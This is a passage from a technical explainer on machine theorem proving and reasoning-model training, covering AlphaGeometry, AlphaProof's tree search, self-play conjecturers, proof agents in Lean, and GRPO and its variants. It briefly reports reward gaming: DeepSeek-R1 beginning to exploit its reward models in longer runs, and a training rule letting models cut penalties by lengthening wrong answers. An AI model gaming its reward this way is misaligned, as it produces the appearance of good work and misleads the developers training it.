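AlphaGeometry 2 uses the same process at a larger scale. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) generated about 300 million theorems from figures up to twice as large. They also balanced the data so that half the proofs used auxiliary points, compared with 9% before. Larger figures required a faster way to discard unnecessary points. For 20 points, the original program needed more than a million trials because it tried removing every possible subset, while the new one tries removing each point in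 turn, which takes only 20.

AlphaGeometry 2 uses several models trained at different sizes, including one with 3.3 billion parameters, that share facts during the search. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems from the 2000 to 2024 Olympiads, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry and 16 for the new symbolic engine alone. It solved the 2024 Olympiad's geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation into formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

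One of their experiments also bears on whether skill from broad mathematical training transfers to a narrow task. They took a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model already trained on mathematics in ordinary language and fine-tuned it on the geometry data. It solved no more of the 50 problems than a model of the same size trained only on geometry, but its suggestions were slightly different, so adding it to the group of models helped.

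### How much the learned points add

Later work with no neural network at all makes AlphaGeometry's original result look less surprising. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, revived a technique from the 1970s that turns a figure into polynomial equations. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, wrote a faster engine and simply added points at random. They then replaced most of the random points with ones chosen by hand-written rules, such as "use a point where three or more lines meet". Here are the results on the set of 30 problems:

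| System | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues, random points | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |
| Duan and colleagues, hand-written rules | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which contains an unjustified step placing three points on a line, so they count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. The flawed step got through because the geometry engine checked the proof, and that engine is newer and much less widely tested than Lean's kernel.

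The random-point result doesn't prove that the language model was useless, because a better engine can make up for poor suggestions. The new engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, which the old one could not. On a new set of 409 problems, adding random points solved 204, the hand-written rules 263 and AlphaGeometry 177, but AlphaGeometry ran with a reduced search to fit on the same machine. The most informative test would pair AlphaGeometry's language model with the new engine, but Duan and colleagues don't report that test.

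Still, the method depends heavily on the engine, which limits the fields that can use it. Trinh and colleagues list what another field would need: a formal language for its objects, a way to sample random starting conditions, an engine that derives consequences, and a way to trace each consequence back to its causes. They expect difficulties even in combinatorics. Nobody has an engine that can list everything that follows from a set of facts in contract law or biology, so this way of making problems is much harder to transfer than AlphaProof's scheduler.

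### Provers that write their own conjectures

A third option is to have the model invent its own statements. In Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, one language model acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer reads a known theorem and writes a new statement, often a variant of it. The prover attempts both the new statements and the original training problems. The prover trains on its correct proofs, and the conjecturer learns to write statements that the current prover can barely prove.

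Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at each new statement. If all 16 succeed, the statement is too easy. If none succeeds, it may be too hard or false, and we can't tell which from the failures. A statement with one or two successes is ideal, because Lean has confirmed that it is true and the prover can still learn from it. As the prover improves, that statement becomes easy and the conjecturer has to find harder ones. The prover and conjecturer cooperate, unlike opponents in Go, but the difficulty rises with ability in a similar way. The method proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean-workbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration.

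The difficulty is keeping the conjectures worthwhile. A conjecturer can keep making problems harder without introducing a new idea, for example by adding terms to a sum. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that Dong and Ma had to filter out artificially complicated statements. They describe the same tendency in Minimo, an earlier system that learned from scratch and whose conjectures grew longer but not deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) adds that the Self-play Theorem Prover's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that the constantly changing data can make training unstable.

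Chen and Li also work out when self-play could keep going. They picture all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving each. A conjecturer takes a known theorem and steps at random to a linked one. The number of provable theorems then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that every finite group of theorems has enough links to the outside. Precisely, there must be a constant κ such that

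κ × (links leaving the group) ≥ (total number of link ends in the group).

With κ = 10, for example, a group with 1,000 link ends must have at least 100 links that lead out of it. The condition rules out bottlenecks, where a large area of mathematics connects to the rest through only a few theorems. It is not known whether real mathematics satisfies the condition, and some areas appear to violate it, since a prover can do endless arithmetic exercises without getting closer to topology.

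Exponential growth in the number of theorems also does not guarantee that they are interesting, since most could be those forty-term sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. Two provers with equally many theorems can differ greatly on this measure if one's theorems are all in a single area and the other's are spread across several. Chen and Li derive a way of choosing conjectures that increases this measure, but the method is so far only a theoretical proposal.

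Conjecturing can also work without further training. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model writes conjectures and tries to prove them, with its earlier proofs in context. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, though the paper describes the notable statements as fairly natural to guess. Lean can certify that such statements are true but can't measure whether they are worth knowing. AlphaProof largely avoided this issue by starting from problems that people had already thought worth asking.

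### Generated tasks for general-purpose models

All these ideas have counterparts in the training of general-purpose models. The simplest is a program that generates puzzles, for example by picking random numbers and building an equation with a known solution for the model to find. Such a program can produce unlimited problems at adjustable difficulty. Reasoning Gym, a public library from 2025, collects more than 100 of these generators, covering areas such as algebra, logic and games, with a checker for each. The tasks are as reliable as the code behind them. But a person has to write every generator, and a model may learn the pattern of each puzzle without learning much else.

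A language model can make its own training tasks from computer code. For example, a function that doubles a number and adds 1 turns the input 5 into the output 11. The model can be asked to predict the output from the function and the input, find an input that produces the output, or work out the function from examples of inputs and outputs. Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, has a language model propose tasks of these three kinds and then solve them, while an ordinary Python program runs the code and checks the answers. As in the Self-play Theorem Prover, the model gets a higher reward for proposing tasks that it can solve only some of the time.

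Longer programs are harder to check. In 2026 *Propose, Solve, Verify* addressed this with formal verification. A proposer generates programming problems, and a solver trains on the solutions that the verifier accepts. The paper avoids unit tests because errors spread. If a faulty solution passes its tests, the solver trains on it and writes more faulty code, and the proposer then misjudges which problems are hard. With the verifier, self-play improved the solver's first-try success on three benchmarks.

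Other projects from around the same time drop the outside checker. In *OpenSIR*, a language model alternates between teacher and student, and the teacher earns rewards for problems that are suitably difficult and cover new concepts. Rewarding variety is a sensible response to the crowding seen in provers, and it doesn't depend on Lean. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* treats improvement as a game that a model plays against itself, and applies this to a small Llama model on mathematics, code and instruction following.

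Choosing problems of the right difficulty depends on a good checker. Suppose a model is asked how many squares there are on a chessboard. Half the time it counts only the small squares and answers 64, and half the time it includes the larger squares they form and answers 204. Its success rate is 50% whichever number is in the answer key, so a scheduler like AlphaProof's would give the question top priority. But the question is ambiguous rather than hard, and more practice would teach the model to guess which interpretation the answer key uses. Using the model's most common answer as the key doesn't help, because if the model makes the same mistake in 7 of 10 attempts, training will reinforce it.

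If a prover proves a Lean statement in half its attempts, the statement is provable, so the failures reflect only the prover's limits. Outside Lean, a mix of successes and failures can mean that the question is hard, vague or wrongly marked, so a scheduler that favours questions with mixed results will select all three kinds. Developers who generate problems for general-purpose models therefore have to check the questions as well as the answers, whereas AlphaProof could largely skip checking the questions.

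## How provers search for a proof

A prover rarely finds a long proof on its first try. A network that picks a suitable tactic nine times in ten gets through 20 in a row without a mistake only about 12% of the time. Search improves the odds by letting the prover try other continuations when one fails. AlphaProof does this with a tree of proof states, while most leading newer provers write a proof and revise it until Lean accepts it. General-purpose models also work by revising text, and attempts to give them a tree like AlphaProof's have had mixed results.

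### AlphaProof's tree search

In AlphaProof's tree, the root is the theorem to prove, each branch is a tactic, and each node is the resulting proof state. Hubert and colleagues describe a search that, like AlphaZero's, runs as a series of simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree, extends it at one point, and updates the numbers along its path.

A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks one tactic after another until it arrives at a state it has not yet explored. At each state it picks the tactic with the highest score:

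score = value + c × prior × √(visits to all tactics from this state) / (visits to this tactic + 1)

The value is γ^(t − 1), where t is the expected number of tactics needed to finish the goal, counting this one, and γ is a constant below 1. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises as t falls. If γ were 0.9, a tactic expected to finish the goal at once would have a value of 1, and the first tactic of an eight-tactic proof would have a value of about 0.48. The prior is the probability the policy assigned to the tactic, and a temperature setting can sharpen or flatten the policy's distribution. The factor c controls how much the search explores, and it grows slowly as visits accumulate.

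Suppose that c is 1 and the search has made 10 visits from a state, all of them to the same tactic:

| | Value | Prior | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tactic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.16 / 11 = 0.67 |
| Untried tactic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.16 / 1 = 0.72 |

The program chooses the untried tactic, even though its value and prior are both lower. An untried tactic has no value yet, so AlphaProof uses the network's estimate for the current state, minus a fixed penalty. If the first visit raises the tactic's value to 0.7, its score becomes 0.87 and the search continues with it. If its value stays at 0.4, its score drops to 0.57, and the search visits the familiar tactic 11 more times before returning to this one.

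When a simulation reaches an unexplored state, the program expands that state. The policy suggests several tactics, Lean runs each of them, and the program discards the ones that fail. It also merges tactics that lead to the same state, ignoring differences in the names or order of the assumptions, and keeps one of them, favoring short tactics that run quickly. The network then estimates how many more tactics are needed to finish the proof. The program passes this estimate back up the path to the root, updating the value of each tactic along the way and adding one to its visit count.

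Tactics that split a goal into independent subgoals need a different rule, because the prover has to solve every subgoal. AlphaProof represents the split as a special node with one branch per subgoal. At these nodes, it replaces the value in the formula with 1 minus the value, which favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If two subgoals have values of 0.8 and 0.3, the search uses 0.2 and 0.7 and starts with the harder one, because work on the easy subgoal is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. The node passes up the estimate for its hardest subgoal, just as AlphaProof's reward counts only the longest branch.

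A Go program can consider every legal move, but AlphaProof considers only the tactics its policy has suggested. If the right tactic isn't among them, searching deeper won't help. AlphaProof therefore uses progressive sampling, which requests another batch of suggestions at a state whenever

batches already sampled ≤ C × (visits to the state)^α.

For example, with C = 1 and α = 0.5, a state with 100 visits would get another batch if it had received 10 or fewer. States that the search visits often therefore get a wider choice of tactics.

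AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole proof attempt, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then search again from the next position. Lean can restore any earlier proof state, so AlphaProof can return to any branch until it finds a proof or the budget runs out.

### What more search bought

Hubert and colleagues measured how much AlphaProof gained from a longer search with the same network. The budgets below are averages per problem, in time on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning:

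| Search per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam test split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |

The longer search used 360 times as much computing and solved 10.5 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems, or about 27 more of the 258. Training had a larger effect on efficiency. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which early versions could not match even with vastly more search. Hubert and colleagues used test-time reinforcement learning for problems that a long search had not solved.

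Short searches were useful for ruling out wrong answers. For several problems at the 2024 Olympiad, contestants had to find an answer as well as prove it, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes searching for a disproof of each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

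Tree search also works on a much smaller scale, though less well. *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open prover that solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. The prover's additions include cycle detection, which stops the search from rewriting a goal back and forth. Much of AlphaProof's strength came from the training behind its search, since it solved 96.3% of a corrected version of miniF2F with two TPU minutes per problem.

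### Writing the whole proof at once

If Lean rejects a whole-proof generator's output, the simplest approach is to generate a new proof from scratch. Making many independent attempts is reasonable because only one has to succeed, and Lean's kernel identifies any that do.

These provers improve a lot if they reason at length in ordinary language before writing the proof. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained one 671-billion-parameter model to work in both ways, and measured its success on miniF2F:

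| Attempts per problem | Proof only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

The reasoning made outputs about nine times as long, averaging 6,752 tokens instead of 762. The extra tokens don't explain the gain, since 32 attempts with reasoning beat 8,192 without it. On PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems in Lean, 1,024 attempts solved 49 of 658 problems with reasoning and 16 without.

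Later whole-proof generators scored higher on miniF2F with fewer attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% with 2,048 independent attempts from a 32-billion-parameter model. The model received no error messages from Lean during the test. This result is hard to compare with tree search at equal compute. Jiang and colleagues warn that a tree-search budget may count states, candidate tactics or expansions, none of which converts neatly into a number of complete proofs.

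When attempts are independent, the hundredth gains nothing from the previous 99. A model that misremembers a theorem's name may repeat the mistake every time. If one line of an attempt is wrong, the prover discards the correct lines too.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Lean makes it possible to check the plan of a proof before anyone has proved the parts. Here is a plan for showing that two numbers with a sum of 2 have squares that add up to at least 2:

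```
theorem squares (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : 2 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : (a + b) ^ 2 + (a - b) ^ 2 = 2 * (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) := by sorry
  rw [h] at h₂
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states a lemma and leaves its proof blank. The last two lines replace `a + b` with 2 and derive the theorem from the lemmas. Lean accepts this file with a warning about the missing proofs, which confirms that the lemmas are sufficient. The prover can then prove each lemma separately. Here each needs one tactic, `positivity` for the first and `ring` for the second.

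Ren and colleagues divided this work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, worked through the problem in ordinary language and wrote the plan, because it was better at planning than at completing Lean proofs. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove each lemma, using earlier lemmas as assumptions where needed. Together they solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, which also supplied some of the training material. The finished 671-billion-parameter prover solved 91.0%.

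Ren and colleagues also used the assembled proofs to teach that larger prover to write a plan and a proof in a single output. At first its proofs often departed from its plans. They added a temporary penalty for leaving out planned lemmas, which improved accuracy, particularly on complex theorems.

Lean can confirm that the lemmas in a plan imply the theorem, but not that they are easier to prove. A plan that passes this check can still be useless, because one of its lemmas might be false or might just restate the theorem.

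*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance's research group, deals with this problem by training a model to write plans. The model is rewarded only if its plan compiles, contains at least three lemmas and gets a high enough grade from a language model, based partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. Another model checks each lemma in ordinary language, and the plan fails if it finds any lemma false. ByteDance's researchers found that this took less computation than looking for a refutation in Lean. The planner's training therefore depends on trained judges, but the kernel still checks every proof the system produces.

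The complete system works through a hard theorem as follows:

1. One model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. The planning model turns it into a Lean plan with unproved lemmas.
3. A prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma.
4. If the prover disproves a lemma, the planner revises the plan. If the prover can't settle a lemma, the system returns to step 1 and treats the lemma as a new theorem.

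This is still a tree search, but each node is a lemma that may take dozens of tactics to prove. The tree is therefore much smaller than one with a node for every proof state, and the prover can choose how to prove each lemma.

### Agents that read error messages

The prover in step 3 is an agent, meaning it can call tools and use the results to decide what to do next. It can submit a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for a relevant theorem or run a Python program. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the agent stores it and never has to write it again. Each attempt allows up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens.

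*Seed-Prover 1.5* presents this as a compromise between provers that call Lean after every tactic and those that call it only once. During training, the agent's average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, while its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. It also learned to search the library when that was useful, making one or two searches per attempt on Putnam problems and about 10 on a set of graduate algebra problems that rely more on Mathlib. The agent alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems with up to 64 attempts each. The complete system, with its planner and a larger budget, solved 88%.

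Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 in two environments. In the multiturn environment, the model submits a proof or disproof and revises it in response to Lean's errors. In the code agent environment, it can also use files and shell commands, and query Lean's language server for the current goals, errors and types. Its tasks there include filling gaps in a partly finished project and building the lemmas that a larger proof needs. When the history becomes too long for the model to process at once, the system compacts it and the model continues. One proof about a data structure took over 2.7 million tokens and 22 compactions.

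This ability to keep working makes a large difference. Mistral AI gave Leanstral eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied the number of tokens allowed per attempt:

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 (7%) |
| 200,000 | 244 (36%) |
| 1 million | 493 (73%) |
| 4 million | 587 (87%) |

Mistral AI says Leanstral costs about $4 per problem and estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least $300 per problem at its highest setting. It also says Leanstral solved 7 more problems, but the benchmark had grown from 660 to 672 problems between the two evaluations, so the success rates are practically equal.

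These figures aren't comparable to AlphaProof's. Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 189 PutnamBench problems, all from even-numbered years since 1990, and put the rest of the benchmark in its training set. The full benchmark goes back to 1962, and its problems are on average easier than recent ones, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5*. That paper nevertheless quotes AlphaProof's best score, 56%, as a result on the full benchmark.

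*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 100 random PutnamBench problems, using the same model throughout to make the comparison fairer. Independent attempts hardly ever proved the most difficult theorems, however many the model made. Showing the model its last attempt and Lean's response helped most. Memory of earlier failures came next, and tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped less. The best form of memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each attempt. The notes led to 7% more proofs than a full record of the last five attempts, at a 20% lower total cost.

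Developers often combine these methods. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a pipeline that generates training data by first trying to write whole proofs, then revising failed proofs using Lean's feedback, and using lemmas only if revision also fails. The resulting model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220 attempts per problem.

### DeepSeek's attempt at a tree of prose

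While developing its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's loop to ordinary text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt in an appendix on methods that failed. DeepSeek prompted its model to tag separate reasoning steps, which gave a search program places to branch. A pretrained value model guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

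One difficulty was the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but then the model could get stuck on the best of several poor lines of reasoning. The other difficulty was the value model, which influenced every step of the search. DeepSeek couldn't make it accurate enough for the model to keep improving from round to round. According to the appendix, tree search guided by a pretrained value model can still help a finished model, and these failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

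Lean tactics and prose steps are both text, so a search has infinitely many possible continuations in either, but Lean narrows the choice at every step. It rejects tactics that don't run, and AlphaProof merges those with the same result, so a batch of suggestions shrinks to a few distinct valid tactics. Prose has no equivalent filter. A program that compares text would explore both "Since n is even, write n = 2k" and "let k be half of n", even though they amount to the same step. An invalid step can also stay in the tree for a long time, since nothing rejects it.

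Exact states also help the network estimate value. Two partial proofs that reach the same Lean proof state are equally close to the end. Each finished proof also gives the network exact training examples, because the program can count the tactics that remained at each point. With prose, the state is the whole text so far, including any unnoticed mistakes, and a correct final answer doesn't show which earlier sentences were necessary or true.

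### Later attempts at tree search

Some researchers have made tree search work for reasoning written in prose, mainly in small models that specialize in mathematics. The survey *Toward large reasoning models* describes rStar-Math, which used tree search to collect reasoning examples and then trained on them in four rounds. It replaced the usual value model with one that learns which reasoning steps are preferable. Picking the better of two steps is easier than scoring each step accurately.

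*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search during reinforcement learning. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and was barely improving after a lot of earlier reinforcement learning. For problems the model rarely solved, the program built a tree of reasoning steps and compared the final answers with the known ones. It scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, then passed each score back along the path to that answer, giving more weight to later steps, so it did not need a separate value model.

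Wu, Xuan and colleagues added tree search to training and raised a model's average score on six mathematical benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95% in 330 GPU hours. Continuing the ordinary training for 1,883 GPU hours reached only 62.02%. But a plain version of the tree search lowered the score to 60.27%, and the gain appeared only after several changes. One was to compare all the open ends of the tree directly when choosing where to continue, instead of working down from the root each time. Another was to train against the wrong path the model was most confident in when every path failed, which worked better than picking one at random.

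The tree can therefore be used outside Lean, at least for mathematics problems with known answers, but it needed a lot of adjustment for a gain of 1.25 points. It is unclear whether a larger model would benefit as much, or whether the method would work on tasks with less reliable checks.

### What general-purpose models use instead

R1 succeeded by reasoning in one long text. After a mistake, it can write that the approach isn't working and try another, so it backtracks without a program to store the branches. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, with a single attempt each. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. The same method, with 64 attempts, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, from 9.3% to only 13.4%.

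The same contrast appears in Lean, where both long reasoning and revision beat large numbers of independent attempts. For proof search, more techniques have passed from general-purpose models to provers than in the other direction. Leanstral's code agent environment is essentially that of a coding assistant, with Lean as the final test. Some proof agents no longer use a specialist prover. The agent in *MerLean-Prover* (2026) used a general-purpose Claude model and solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, compared with 11 for Seed-Prover 1.5.

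Tree search has also returned to provers in a coarser form, where each branch can hold a whole plan instead of one tactic. A single agent can keep repairing its first plan when it should abandon it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) addresses this by keeping several partial proofs open. A language model, instead of a formula like AlphaProof's, selects the proof that looks most promising, and a second agent tries to extend it.

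A general-purpose model could use a tree like this for other work, since it can divide a software project or a research question into parts and assign each part to an agent. But outside Lean it lacks a way to check the division. Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas implies the theorem before the prover tries to prove them, whereas a team of agents may complete every part of a research plan and only then discover that the parts don't answer the question.

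## How the model learns from its own proofs

After Lean marks an attempt right or wrong, a training rule uses that mark to update the model's parameters. AlphaProof uses a form of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate successful proofs and ignores failures. DeepSeek-R1 and many other open reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a method derived from it, which trains the model on both successes and failures. Developers can also apply rules like these at test time, to a problem nobody has solved yet.

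### Expert iteration

In expert iteration, the model repeatedly attempts to prove statements, discards the attempts that fail the check, and trains to imitate the rest, just as it earlier trained to imitate human proofs. The model can improve by imitating itself because the checker adds information that the model lacked. Suppose a prover starts a certain kind of proof with the tactic `simp` 80% of the time and with `induction` 20% of the time. Proofs that start with `simp` succeed 5% of the time, and those that start with `induction` succeed 50% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 4 `simp` proofs and 10 `induction` proofs pass. If the model then copies the proportions among the successes, it will start with `induction` 71% of the time, and after another round 96% of the time.

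AlphaProof's main training loop works much like this, except that each attempt is a tree search and there are no separate rounds. Many machines search for proofs continuously while another process, the learner, updates the network. Hubert and colleagues send the learner only completed proofs and disproofs. A failed attempt changes only the scheduler's record for that statement. Each training batch contains 4,096 pairs of a proof state and a tactic, 90% of them from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from human proofs in Mathlib. In a million training steps, each of the 300,000 human pairs comes up about 1,400 times.

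The human examples probably help the network keep what it learned from Mathlib, but its proofs still don't read like human ones. The sample proofs in Hubert and colleagues' supplement are hard to read, and many name a variable `and`. The reward favours short proofs and doesn't account for clarity.

The network has two outputs, so training reduces two errors at once:

total loss = policy loss + 0.001 × value loss

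The policy loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the tactic used in the proof. The loss is 1.39 if *p* is 0.25 and drops to 0.69 if *p* rises to 0.5. The value loss measures the error in the predicted number of remaining tactics. Because all the examples come from finished proofs, the network is trained on how long successful proofs tend to be, but not on dead ends.

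### GRPO and an example

With GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and the rule compares each attempt's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other results give these advantages:

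| Successes out of 8 | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of 8 contain a success, whereas at a 50% success rate more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. GRPO therefore needs problems of medium difficulty, like the ones AlphaProof's scheduler favours.

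The full rule also limits how far one group can move the model. For each token, training maximizes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D.

Here A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

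All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a wasted paragraph in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO modifies, is meant to assign credit more precisely. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected final reward at each token. DeepSeek dropped this network because it requires extra compute, and because a model that reasons at length may later retract what it has written, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO on competition mathematics, but that careful tuning nearly closed the gap. GRPO's main benefit therefore seems to be that it takes less compute and is easier to run.

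### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model that does mathematics in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning, the model made 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 school and competition questions. The rewards came from a trained model that scored the answers, so this first use of GRPO had no exact checker. The training raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

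A year later, DeepSeek used GRPO on a much larger scale to train R1-Zero, starting from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning and replacing the trained scorer with fixed rules. These rules rewarded a correct final answer, or code that passed its tests, and gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this.

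However, the base model may have seen such examples. DeepSeek says its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then have selected and strengthened habits the base model already had.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages:

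| Model | Training added at this stage | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (for comparison) | GRPO directly on the base model | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | GRPO, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on selected model outputs and on non-reasoning data | 78.1% |
| R1 | GRPO on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% |

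The selected outputs in Dev3 came from rejection sampling, which generates many attempts and keeps the good ones for fine-tuning. This is one round of expert iteration, so R1's training combined both rules. In the last stage, trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, but DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

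The reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had automatic checks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

### The variants in use in 2026

Developers have since modified almost every part of GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, the advantages in the example with 2 successes out of 8 become +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Dr. GRPO also stops averaging over the tokens of each attempt. With that averaging, each token in a 10,000-token failure receives a hundredth of the penalty that each token in a 100-token failure receives, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer.

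*DISPO* (2026) lists four changes in DAPO, a popular successor. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt got the same result, weights all tokens in a group equally, penalizes overlong answers, and allows probabilities to rise further than they can fall in one update. The last change encourages the model to explore unlikely continuations. CISPO keeps most of these changes but lets every token contribute to learning, including those that clipping would exclude. GSPO compares the new and old probabilities of whole attempts instead of single tokens. According to *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes training more stable, including in models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

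None of these changes produces a training signal when every attempt at a question fails. For such questions, *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) attaches a small set of extra parameters to the model while it generates attempts, in the hope that some will succeed.

Lean provers now use the same methods. Ji and colleagues trained their prover with DAPO, making 24 attempts at each statement and using those attempts only if they included both valid and invalid proofs. To make such mixed results common, they first tested each statement with 8 attempts and kept it if between 1 and 4 succeeded. This left 3,800 training statements for one of their starting models and 1,700 for the other.

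### Which field supplied the method

The update rule behind today's reasoning models came from chatbot training rather than theorem proving, although provers were learning from machine-checked attempts years before R1. PPO was already a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences when DeepSeek turned it into GRPO for mathematics questions with final answers. DeepSeek then used GRPO for general reasoning, and developers of Lean provers adopted it afterwards. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeekMath and R1 used no formal proofs.

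Provers have a stronger claim to expert iteration, but they weren't its only source. Hubert and colleagues compare the training of their Lean translator to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method that trained a language model on its own successful reasoning in ordinary language. AlphaProof's own training loop came from board games. Provers showed early on that a model can improve a great deal by training on checked attempts, which may have encouraged others. But R1's training would have worked the same way if nobody had built a neural theorem prover.

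### AlphaProof's training on a single problem

A problem that AlphaProof can't solve presents a difficulty for expert iteration, because every attempt fails and there is nothing to imitate. Test-time reinforcement learning gets around this by making hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some of them easy enough to solve. Suppose the target is to prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ a + b + c for positive numbers with abc = 1. Useful variants might include these:

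| Change | Variant |
|---|---|
| Simplify | If ab = 1, then a² + b² ≥ a + b |
| Propose a lemma | If abc = 1, then a + b + c ≥ 3 |
| Generalize | The same inequality holds whenever abc ≥ 1 |
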